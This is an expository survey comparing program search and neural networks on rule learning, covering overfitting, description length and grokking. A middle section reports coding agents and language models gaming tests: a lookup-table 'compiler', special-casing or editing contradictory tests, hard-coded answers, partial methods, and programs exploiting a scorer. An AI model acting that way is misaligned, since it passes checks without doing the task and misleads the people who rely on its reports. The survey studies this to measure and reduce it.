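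People and programs went through eleven trials per rule. On each trial, they received an input, predicted the whole output list and then received the correct list. A learner counted as having acquired a rule once all its remaining predictions were right. At least half of the people acquired 54 of the 100 rules within eight trials, although most had little or no programming experience.

One program learner listed candidates roughly from shortest to longest and took the first that fitted. This is close to the ideal learner of the counting argument, but it did no better than the bottom quarter of people. Although it tried more than a million programs per trial, most of the rules were too long for it to reach. Two other program learners matched people when allowed 500,000 search steps per trial. Both made random changes to a current program and tended to keep changes that improved a combined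 score for simplicity and fit.

Only one of these two, the paper's own MPL, still performed well with 5,000 steps. It searches for metaprograms, which are instructions for deriving a program from the examples. For the harder rule above, the metaprogram has two instructions. The first copies all the examples into the program as a memorised list. The second lines up the examples, keeps whatever they have in common and puts variables where they differ, which leaves the rule. Overfitting is thus the first step towards generalising, provided that a later step shortens the memorised list.

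MPL scores each candidate by combining the length of the metaprogram with the length of the program it produces. MPL performed much worse when either length was removed from the score. A score based only on the metaprogram's length would barely penalise "memorise everything", because that instruction is very short.

Both of the study's neural learners also wrote programs, so the study is sometimes relevant to networks only indirectly. RobustFill had trained for three days on random programs. Codex, a 2021 language model for code, gave a single answer per trial and learned about as many rules as a person at the 25th percentile. None of the six learners predicted the output list directly, so the results compare ways of searching for programs and do not show how a network that didn't write programs would have done.

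### Counting letters without a limit

Strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, allow a stricter test. A program needs only a counter to handle them at any length. A recurrent network, which reads one letter at a time and carries a memory from each letter to the next, can also count. The learner must predict each next letter and the end of the string. The next letter is uncertain during the a's, but the first b determines the rest of the string.

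Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise

bits to describe the network + bits to encode the training strings with its predictions

This is the two-part message that Zhu and Srebro analysed with λ = 1. Its length changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent has no useful gradient to work with. Lan and colleagues instead evolved 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations with a genetic algorithm that could also add and remove units. From 100 training strings, the algorithm found a network for strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, which they proved correct for every length.

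For comparison, they trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks by gradient descent and chose the best by its results on the test set, which favours the standard networks. The best scored 99.8% on the determined letters, but a network that always predicts another b would match that score on a string with 500 b's, getting 499 of 500 letters right. On binary addition, the evolved network scored 100% and the best standard one 75%, again after 100 examples.

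A preference for short networks did worse when data were scarce. On strings of four letters in equal numbers, the evolved network scored 68.6% after training on 100 strings, against 99.8% for the standard network, but it reached 99.9% with 500 strings. The same thing happened in the worked example, where `x==3` was the shortest program until the number 6 appeared. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) later tested networks on such languages and still found that those trained to minimise description length generalised better and from less data overall.

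### When the objective prefers the wrong network

The evolved networks differed from the standard ones in both their objective and search method, so either could explain the gap. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, separated the two by keeping the architecture fixed and building the correct solution by hand. Their network is an LSTM, a common recurrent design. It handles strings of any length by keeping a count in memory that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. The string should end when the count returns to zero.

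They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, with various penalties and stopping rules. The longest training string had 21 a's. The best trained network was correct for up to 72 a's and failed at 73, where its count had drifted enough that it predicted the end one letter too early. On all lengths up to 1,500 it scored 77.3%.

Gradient descent may simply have missed the correct network. Lan and colleagues tested this by calculating each objective's score, where lower is better, in the regions around the hand-built network and the trained one.

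| Objective | Lowest score near the hand-built network | Lowest score near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With a penalty on the size of the weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With a penalty on their squares (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

With either penalty, the network that cannot count scores much better than the correct one. Without a penalty the two tie, and a third network, trained without early stopping, scores slightly better than both at 0.357, although it gets only 65% of the test letters right. So even a perfect search with any of the usual objectives would have moved away from the correct network, which ranks first only when the objective is description length.

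L2 penalises large weights, but a small weight can take more bits to write down than a large one. The hand-built network needs some parts of its memory mechanism to be fully open or fully shut to keep the count exact. This takes large weights, and Lan and colleagues used 127. L2 penalises a weight by its square, which here is 16,129, so the penalty is severe. But their encoding writes weights as fractions, and 127 takes only about 19 bits. A weight of 0.02234 incurs almost no L2 penalty, yet written as 1,117/50,000 it takes about 57 bits. A network can therefore store a good deal of memorised detail in small, finely tuned weights with little L2 penalty.

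Lan and colleagues examined only the neighbourhoods of particular networks, along randomly chosen directions. They acknowledge that a network outside those neighbourhoods might do well under the usual penalties, or badly under description length.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the test to six artificial languages, including nested brackets, addition formulas and a fragment of English. They started every search from a correct network to see whether the search would keep a solution it didn't have to find. With the usual penalties or none, the search moved away from it. Gradient descent also moved away in the three languages where they could apply it.

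Minimising description length kept the search close to the correct network, though not always at it. For strings of matched round and square brackets, the L2 penalty led the search to a network that encoded the training strings in 125 fewer bits than the correct one but took 1,669 more bits to describe. It had fitted accidents of the sample, and its error on test strings was 21% above the minimum. Under description length, the search found a network that was 252 bits shorter than the correct one and needed 9 more bits to encode the training strings. This lowered the total description length, but the network was no longer perfect, with an error 2% above the minimum. The results for the fragment of English were similar.

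When Abudy and colleagues let the search change only the weights, the methods differed much less. For a's followed by b's, every method stayed within 0.2% of the minimum. Much of the difference in the larger experiment came from units and connections that the search was free to add.

### When the search misses a good objective

If the usual objective is the problem, one remedy is to have gradient descent minimise a measure of description length that changes smoothly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed one for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Groups of weights share a distribution made of several bell curves. A weight takes few bits to describe if it is near the centre of a curve, and almost none if its exact value doesn't matter. Shaw and colleagues prove that, as the networks get larger, the lowest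 value of this objective comes within a constant of the best that any comparable code can achieve, though the constant may be large, as with the invariance theorem.

The parity experiment evaluated the objective by training networks on shorter bit strings and testing them on longer ones. All the networks fitted the training strings exactly.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Correct on longer strings |
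|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction error only | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Set from a known solution | Description length | about 870 | 100% |

The objective clearly favours the network that generalises, whose description is some 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent from a random start ended far from it. In the counting experiments, by contrast, the objective itself ranked the correct network below a worse one. Correcting the objective is therefore not enough to make gradient descent find the network that generalises.

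Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network that only had to copy its input. During training, the bell curves merged into a single broad one, so the weights could no longer settle at a few distinct values with little penalty. They suggest trying different objectives or training methods that prevent the merging. Their result is evidence against the strongest version of Furman's hypothesis, since gradient descent failed to find a short program even when the objective rewarded short ones. But it concerns only one task and one way of penalising weights, and other architectures may be easier to search.

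### Gradient search in a learned language

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Neural Language Interpreter, an architecture that learns its own vocabulary of instructions from examples instead of being given a programming language. One network takes a few input-output pairs and produces a candidate sequence of instructions. Another executes the instructions one at a time, using the same weights at every step.

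During training, the system represents each instruction as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, which gradually narrows towards a single choice. Because the blend varies smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the proposed instructions for a new task until they reproduce the examples, while the weights of the network that executes them stay fixed.

In one experiment, the training tasks shifted a sequence to the left by one to five places, and the test tasks by six to ten. The system's first proposals were never right on the longer shifts, but after gradient search it scored 99%. Ordinary networks that read the examples and answered directly scored 0%, as did networks that trained further on each test task. The system's learned instructions included one that shifts by one place and another that shifts by two, which the search combined to make longer shifts. For a shift of eight, it used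 the one-place instruction four times and the two-place instruction twice.

The system also scored 100% on short shifts after training only on long ones, and 91% when it had to combine operations it had seen only one at a time. No competing method exceeded 29% on any of the three tests. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed either the step-by-step execution or the discrete vocabulary, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

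Gradient descent can therefore find programs when the architecture provides reusable parts and a way to repeat them. That supports part of Furman's view, but the ordinary networks given the same examples did not assemble such parts. The system still has no conditional branches, and it can't learn one instruction for "add k" that works for any k. On a larger collection of list-processing tasks, it was competitive with methods trained on the correct programs but did not clearly beat them.

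### Using a network to choose among programs

Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, use a language model's direct predictions to choose among programs that fit the same examples. Suppose the only example turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". One program might copy everything between the comma and the bracket, and another might copy only the word after the comma. Given "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)", the second program returns "State: New", which a language model that has learned the names of American states can reject.

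Their method runs every program that fits the examples on the test inputs, whose answers are unknown. It picks an input on which the programs disagree, uses the language model to choose the correct output from theirs, and discards the programs that gave a different one. It repeats this until the remaining programs agree. To save queries, it picks the input that would eliminate the most programs in the worst case.

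The next table gives the share of tasks on which every test output was right. Each task had one training example, and the Python tasks also came with an English description.

| Tasks | A random program that fits | Direct prediction | Programs chosen by predicted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text transformations | 66.6% | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| Python functions | 70.6% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| One-dimensional grid puzzles | 24.0% | 41.9% | 71.8% |

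Direct prediction did better than programs on text and grids but worse on the Python functions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the text and grid tasks drawing on world knowledge and pattern recognition, and the Python functions on step-by-step calculation. But on the Python functions, the two methods got almost the same share of individual outputs right, 87.2% for direct prediction and 88.2% for a random program. A program with the wrong rule tends to fail on many inputs of the same task, while a direct predictor's errors are scattered across tasks and so spoil more of them when all ten outputs have to be right.

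These figures cover only tasks whose candidates included both a right and a wrong program, so they overstate how often the method works. On the full collections, adding the method to an existing program generator raised accuracy from 78% to 84% on text, from 71% to 74% on Python functions and from 17% to 49% on grids. The language model that judged the outputs was also stronger than the one that wrote the programs. When the weaker model did both jobs, direct prediction still beat a random program on text, by 72% to 67%, and lost by a wider margin on the Python functions.

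### Soft exceptions and borrowed languages

In these experiments, networks do best where a rule is hard to state exactly, as with the shape that is more horizontal than vertical, or where many small influences add up, as within the normal range of halos. They probably also do well on rules with many soft exceptions. A program for the English past tense can add "-ed" and list the irregular verbs, but each listed verb makes it longer. The exceptions also resemble one another, so someone who knows "sing" and "sang" can guess "rang" from "ring", though the same guess fails for "bring". A learner that blends the answers of similar cases can use such partial patterns without a separate rule for each. Researchers have long disputed whether people do this or apply rules, and Rule and colleagues cite that dispute as a reason for caution about rule-based theories.

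Where program search did better than networks, its designers had usually given it a suitable language. Rule and colleagues wrote 250 list functions but compared the learners only on the 100 that a small set of operations could express, and they mostly chose problems suited to the kinds of reasoning built into MPL. They say that other operations would almost certainly have given different results. Abudy and colleagues let their search use the same special functions as the correct networks. Cranmer and colleagues included powers and division in their search for physical laws, and their graph network had a built-in assumption that the influences of neighbours add up.

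Such experiments can compare search methods within a language, or objectives within an architecture, but they can't establish that programs would beat networks on rules written by someone who had other operations in mind. This is less of a problem for Li and colleagues' test, because Chollet had published the puzzles years earlier and Python can express any of them. But Li and colleagues added a library of helpful functions, such as one for detecting symmetry, after studying ARC's training puzzles. They also generated all their synthetic puzzles with Python code, so the direct predictor too learned from rules that are easy to program. Both models did better than people on the puzzles that people find hardest, and worse on those that people find easiest.

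MPL's failures show how much can depend on the supplied operations. On twelve rules it made no correct predictions, even with 500,000 steps per trial. All twelve involve recursion, and for eleven of them MPL had no instruction that matched the pattern of repetition. They include finding the largest number in a list, adding up its elements and reversing it. People were right well over half the time on each of these three.

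## When programs fit their examples and are still wrong

Program search depends heavily on the operations it is given, so a richer language may fix some of its failures. But a richer language also contains more spurious programs, which pass every given example without being the intended rule. The harm these additions cause suggests that programs do not resist overfitting merely because they are programs.

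### Richer grammars and more wrong candidates

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured the harm overfitting does in a type of program search that includes a checker. The search starts from a complete logical specification of what the program must do and a grammar listing the operations it may use. A learner proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far. The checker either proves that the program meets the specification or returns a counterexample, an input the program gets wrong, together with a correct answer. The learner's next program must fit the counterexample too. In the worked example, a learner that proposed `x==3` might get back the number 6 with the answer "true".

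Padhi and colleagues ran five search tools on 180 problems with six grammars, each containing the one before, and allowed 30 minutes per run. Each problem asked for a loop invariant, a statement about a program's variables that stays true each time a loop repeats and is strong enough to prove the final result correct. With a richer grammar, every tool failed on some problems that it could solve with a poorer one. For example, allowing multiplication by a constant made CVC4 fail on 21 such problems.

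In one problem, a loop counts x up from 0 to n. Another variable, y, starts at m and goes up by one at each step after x has passed m. The tool LoopInvGen had to find an invariant proving that y ends up equal to n.

| What each grammar adds | Time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | no solution | |
| Comparisons such as < | 0.32 s | 19 |
| Addition and subtraction | 2.49 s | 57 |
| Multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
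| Multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Any whole-number arithmetic | 68.0 s | 88 |

With the richest grammar, LoopInvGen needed 31 more rounds to find the same invariant it had found with multiplication by a constant. One earlier candidate included the condition y × (m − 1) = m, which fitted the examples but has no evident connection with the loop.

To see how common this was, Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem with different grammars. The richer grammar was slower in 65% of the pairs. In 67% of these slower cases, the number of rounds did not change, so the slowdown came mainly from the larger search space. The number of rounds rose in 27% of them, or about 18% of all pairs. When a richer grammar needed more rounds, it was also slower in 79% of cases. Overfitting therefore contributed to the slowdowns but was not their main cause,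 at least in LoopInvGen, the only tool they examined this way.

They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem. For any learner and any limit on the number of counterexamples, a rich enough grammar contains a rule that the learner cannot find within the limit but another learner could. A learner's proposals depend only on the counterexamples it has received, so it can propose at most one rule for each possible sequence of counterexamples. For yes-or-no rules about the numbers 1 to 20 and a limit of two counterexamples, there is one empty sequence, 40 sequences of length one and 20 · 19 · 4 = 1,520 of length two. If the grammar can express more than 1,561 of the roughly one million possible rules, the learner will never propose some of them. The theorem does not imply that anyone would want the missing rules, and a learner that tries short programs first will mostly miss long ones.

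One remedy was to run the same tool with several grammars at once, from the least to the most expressive, and take the first solution. Adding richer grammars then led to fewer failures instead of more. Another remedy was to interleave the grammars in a single search. A version of LoopInvGen that does this solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, while the competition's winner had solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. Both remedies favour simplicity because they try programs built from few kinds of operation early.

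In all these runs, a wrong candidate only delayed the search, because the checker rejected it. Padhi and colleagues' definition of overfitting excludes searches that have only examples, since any program that fits the examples then counts as a solution. Such a search would have returned the first spurious program it found.

### Repairs that pass the tests

Software developers seldom have a complete specification, but they usually have tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, much like a training example. Automated program repair tools take a program that fails at least one test and search for a patch, a change to the code that makes all the tests pass. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes two ways a patch can overfit. The patch may fix only some of the faulty cases, for instance by checking for the exact value in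 the failing test, or it may break cases that the program used to handle correctly.

Most patches from early program repair tools overfitted. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, in which 92% to 98% of the patches from three tools overfitted, and a 2018 study by Le and colleagues, in which 73% to 81% overfitted on two collections of C programs.

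Tools based on language models do much better, although the rates come from different collections of bugs. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three of them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. This benchmark accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues also ran the developers' other tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would distinguish each accepted patch from the developers' own, and 29.6% behaved differently in at least one case. Not every difference is a mistake, and after inspecting a sample, they estimated that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong.

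One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The library falsely reported imaginary coordinates whenever someone created a point with automatic evaluation switched off. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This stopped the false reports and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the same 500 problems, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about one in five of the previously accepted patches from the 30 leading systems, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But a patch that fails a stricter test is not always wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes benchmark tests that require more than the problem description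 does. In one case, a patch stopped a crash by handling an invalid date the way the program already handled others, but still failed. On tasks that two language models had flagged for this fault, 61% of the patches that failed only the evaluation tests passed once the tests were relaxed.

Revising a patch until it passes a test may make overfitting worse. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a patch and a test for each of 449 problems, without showing it the developers' tests. At the first attempt, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 22% of these failed the developers' tests. The system then revised the other 220 for up to 15 rounds each. Only 22 of them then passed the generated test, and 14 of those (64%) failed the developers' tests. The problems left for revision were probably harder, which may explain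 part of the difference. Even when the system had access to the developers' tests for the new behaviour, 6% of the patches that passed them broke something else.

### Code written for the visible tests

A language model that can read the tests can write a program that recognises them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 large programming tasks to coding agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps. The agents could see a specification and tests of single features. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. One task was to write a C compiler. In one run, the agent put each visible test program through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up its input in the table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

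This is the memorised list from the worked example on a larger scale. The same run earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because its visible score was higher. A preference for short programs would have led to the same choice, since the table is less than half as long as the compiler. If the table grew in proportion to the number of tests, it would need nearly three times as many tests to become longer than even this unfinished compiler.

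Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program handled each feature separately and failed when they had to work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores widened with the size of the task, and longer searches did not reliably close it. Among the worst runs (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length, with wide variation between tasks.

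How often models cheat on purpose depends heavily on the task and the instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the specification, for instance by changing one expected answer. They told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% in a set of short, self-contained problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that special-cased the altered test, while the other models mostly edited the test file. On short problems with two contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

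Hard-coding is much less common when the tests are sound. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial agents 145 hard programming problems with sound tests, and full access to most of those tests. The agents hard-coded answers to between 0% and 2.1% of the problems. They did so for 22% to 44% of nine other problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers or violated the problem statement. One agent, Claude Code, also submitted partial methods for 21% of the 145 problems. Such a program might compute the answer for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually correct.

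Training can make models more likely to exploit tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to do this in a controlled exercise also did it more often on ordinary coding problems. The highest rate, after reinforcement learning, was 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. This figure counts only programs that copied values from the tests or returned fixed answers, because ordinary bugs can also make a program fail hidden tests.

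A program can even pass the hidden tests without being what the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. Agents without access to the tests wrote genuine libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. When agents could run the tests but not read their code, 11 of 12 runs passed at least 221. In seven of these, the page did some of the library's work itself, and the matching library code was unused or missing.

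### Programs that exploit a scorer

Evolutionary code search is a genetic algorithm in which a language model proposes changes to programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, AlphaEvolve. An evaluator gives each program a score instead of a pass or fail, and the score covers only what the evaluator's designer thought to check.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three such methods 40 times each on several tasks. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The evaluator did not check that a schedule contained all 100. The winning program scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Another method's best program left out about 45 transactions in one of its three workloads.

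Only two of the winning method's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding it, and ten runs have a 40% chance. Someone who runs more searches and keeps the highest-scoring program is therefore more likely to end up with one that exploits the evaluator.

### How many attempts the examples can support

Wrong programs can also pass their tests by luck. Of 1,000 programs with a 5% error rate, about six would pass 100 random tests. If a search draws N candidates without using the tests to choose them, the number of tests that the counting bound requires grows only with the logarithm of N. To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 99% confidence, the bound requires 93 tests for one candidate and 277 for 10,000, so a few hundred tests are enough for such a search to try thousands of candidates.

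The condition fails when a model writes or revises its programs to fit the tests. The count must then include every program the search might have returned if the tests had been different, and this number can double with each bit of length. A program of 2,900 lines with 30 characters each is about 700,000 bits long, so the same guarantee would require nearly ten million tests. Zhao and colleagues provided an average of 59 visible tests per task. If a search keeps any program that passes, regardless of length, the bound usually guarantees nothing.

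Charging for length restores a guarantee. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, use a version of the bound that covers all lengths at once. If a program of L characters, drawn from an alphabet of A symbols, fits all m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ (L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

The factor 2L² divides the accepted risk δ among the possible program lengths. Length L gets δ/(2L²), and the shares add up to less than δ. A search may consider programs of any length, but a longer program must fit more examples for the same guarantee to hold.

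In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write up to 200 programs for each of a set of short Python problems, and kept the first that passed the standard tests. They then used a larger set of tests to find which of the kept programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs among those kept rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the hard ones that remained. If a wrong program is assumed to do four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in one comparison. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, so some could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. This ceiling on accuracy disappears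 with a proof checker, because it never accepts a wrong proof.

### When a program that fits is likely to be right

Singhal and colleagues also describe a search in which a language model sees some of the labelled examples and proposes programs. The search keeps the program with the fewest errors on held-out examples, and the model receives no feedback from those examples. With 200 labelled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule for tasks such as parity and primality, and many of its programs worked on inputs far longer than those in training. Transformers trained by gradient descent could fit the same training examples but did not generalise reliably.

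With held-out examples, the bound on a program's error depends on the number of candidates rather than their length. If one of 1,000 candidates gets all 100 held-out examples right, its error is below 12% with 99% confidence. The rules also suited the method, because they have short programs and probably appear in a language model's training text. In a search for the primality rule, the model began with patterns in the digits, moved on to remainders, and finally proposed the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method from number theory. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about rules that nobody has written down.

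Preferring short programs helps only if the examples rule out the shorter wrong ones, as the number 6 ruled out `x==3`. A checker supplies such examples efficiently, because each counterexample eliminates the current candidate. LoopInvGen needed at most 88 rounds to reach a provably correct invariant, whereas the counting bound requires hundreds of random examples just to guarantee an error of at most 5%. Extra tests from other sources are less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but widened by 25 points on the C compiler.

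Held-out tests are good at catching hard-coded answers. In *X-Coder* (2026), 60 of 700 programs contained hard-coded answers or bare guesses, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. Partial methods are harder to catch. Gabor and colleagues found three that also passed the held-out tests, because those tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and missed the same cases.

Held-out tests also stop being a fair check once someone revises a program because of their results, since they have then become training examples. New tests are needed, and they are difficult to write. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. Their checks missed a faulty program on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct one on 15% to 27%.

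## How small networks move from stored answers to a rule

A program search keeps a spurious program until a new example rules it out, but some neural networks change their answers to new cases without receiving any new examples. They first fit the training examples by storing the answers. Much later, when almost no training error remains, they switch to a procedure that also works on cases they have never seen. Researchers call this late change grokking. It occurs in networks small enough for people to work out the procedure from the weights, so it gives the clearest evidence on whether gradient descent can find something like a program.

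### Filling in a table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small Transformers to complete tables of simple operations. Their best-known table is division modulo 97, which uses clock arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96, where counting returns to 0 after 96. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them.

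The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so copying answers from similar examples is useless. In a table of sums, for instance, the stored pairs most similar to a new pair share one number with it. Changing the other number always changes the sum, so these stored pairs all have the wrong answer. A nearest-neighbour rule would score 0%, which is worse than guessing.

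The network fitted the training half of the division table in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed for 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of permutations of five objects, training on 25% to 30% of the entries. Each percentage point they removed raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes that time five to eight times longer. The time to fit the training answers hardly changed. With much more data, the network learned the training and held-out entries at almost the same time. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments.

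The network failed to learn some rules. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only stored the answers, even when trained on 95% of the table. It did learn division modulo 97, although `(x**3+x*y*y+y)%97` and `x*pow(y,-1,97)%97` are both 17 characters long. Length in Python was again a poor guide to which rules gradient descent would find.

Power and colleagues also gave some of the training entries wrong answers. The network eventually fitted every wrong answer, but up to 1,000 of them had little effect on how well it generalised. It therefore behaved more like the true rule with a list of exceptions than like the shortest program that fits noisy data, in which the change made to fit the wrong answers also causes errors on new cases. With 2,000 or 3,000 wrong answers, the network generalised much less readily.

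### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after the jump. Later summaries often confuse their set-up with the earlier one.

| | Power and colleagues, best-known run | Nanda and colleagues, main run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Division modulo 97 | Addition modulo 113 |
| Layers in the Transformer | 2 | 1 |
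| Training examples | 4,656 (50% of the table) | about 3,830 (30%) |
| Weight decay | none | strong |
| Steps to fit the training answers | under 1,000 | within about 1,400 |
| Steps until the held-out answers were nearly all right | close to 1,000,000 | somewhat over 10,000 |

The network that learned addition represents each number a as the point on a circle at angle wa, which it stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. Adding 113 to a number moves its point through k complete turns, so 130 lands on the same point as 17 and the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

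The middle of the network then adds the angles of the two numbers, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but with a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. For 60 + 70, the right answer is 17. With k = 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, just short of a full turn. The network avoids such near-ties by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else. If all five have equal weight, 17 scores 5, while 25 scores 1.4 and no wrong answer scores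 above 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the trained network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 units closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the already tiny loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Under this account, ten directions in that layer should carry the sines and cosines of the summed angles. Deleting those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

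This result is consistent with Chollet's claim that networks only interpolate in a space they have learned, because the new pairs lie among the old ones on the circle. Feeding sin x and cos x to a network similarly turned extrapolation into interpolation, but a person supplied that circle, whereas gradient descent constructed this one from unordered symbols. Gradient descent can therefore find at least one space that encodes an exact rule.

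### Changes before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they tested saved copies of the network from earlier in training. In one measurement, they kept only those frequencies in the output to see how well the rule alone would do. In the other, they removed the frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs to see how far it relied on stored answers.

In the first 1,400 steps the network stored the answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 its training and test losses stayed flat, but deleting the frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs, so it was coming to rely on the rule even for pairs whose answers it had already stored. The sum of its squared weights fell over the same period. Held-out accuracy jumped only after about step 9,400, when the rule was largely complete and weight decay was removing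 the stored answers. Until then, the stored answers presumably interfered with the rule on new pairs.

The sudden jump therefore hides a gradual change. But researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that researchers typically derive these measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. It also describes grokking as the setting where they have demonstrated this approach most completely. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when a jump would come.

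### The cost of storing answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network keeps changing after it fits the training data perfectly. A network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which means making the output for the right answer larger relative to the others. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. If the rule is more efficient than the stored answers but slower to learn, the network stores answers first, then gradually strengthens the rule and weakens the stored answers.

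One simulation used two fixed lookup tables, one right everywhere and the other right only on the training examples, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. It reproduced the late jump in generalisation. When the general table was made less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, the test loss fell without a delay.

Which mechanism is more efficient depends on the number of examples. Each new example gives the network another answer to store, but a rule that is already right needs no change. The rule should therefore become more efficient than storing answers once the dataset passes a critical size.

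The worked example with divisibility by 3 had a similar threshold, but here size is measured in weights instead of characters, which makes a large difference. For addition modulo 113, storing two numbers and their sum takes about 20 bits. The expression `(a+b)%113` takes 72 bits, and saying which symbol stands for which number takes roughly 610 more. A preference for short programs would favour the rule after about 34 examples. Varma and colleagues put the network's typical threshold somewhat below 1,500 examples.

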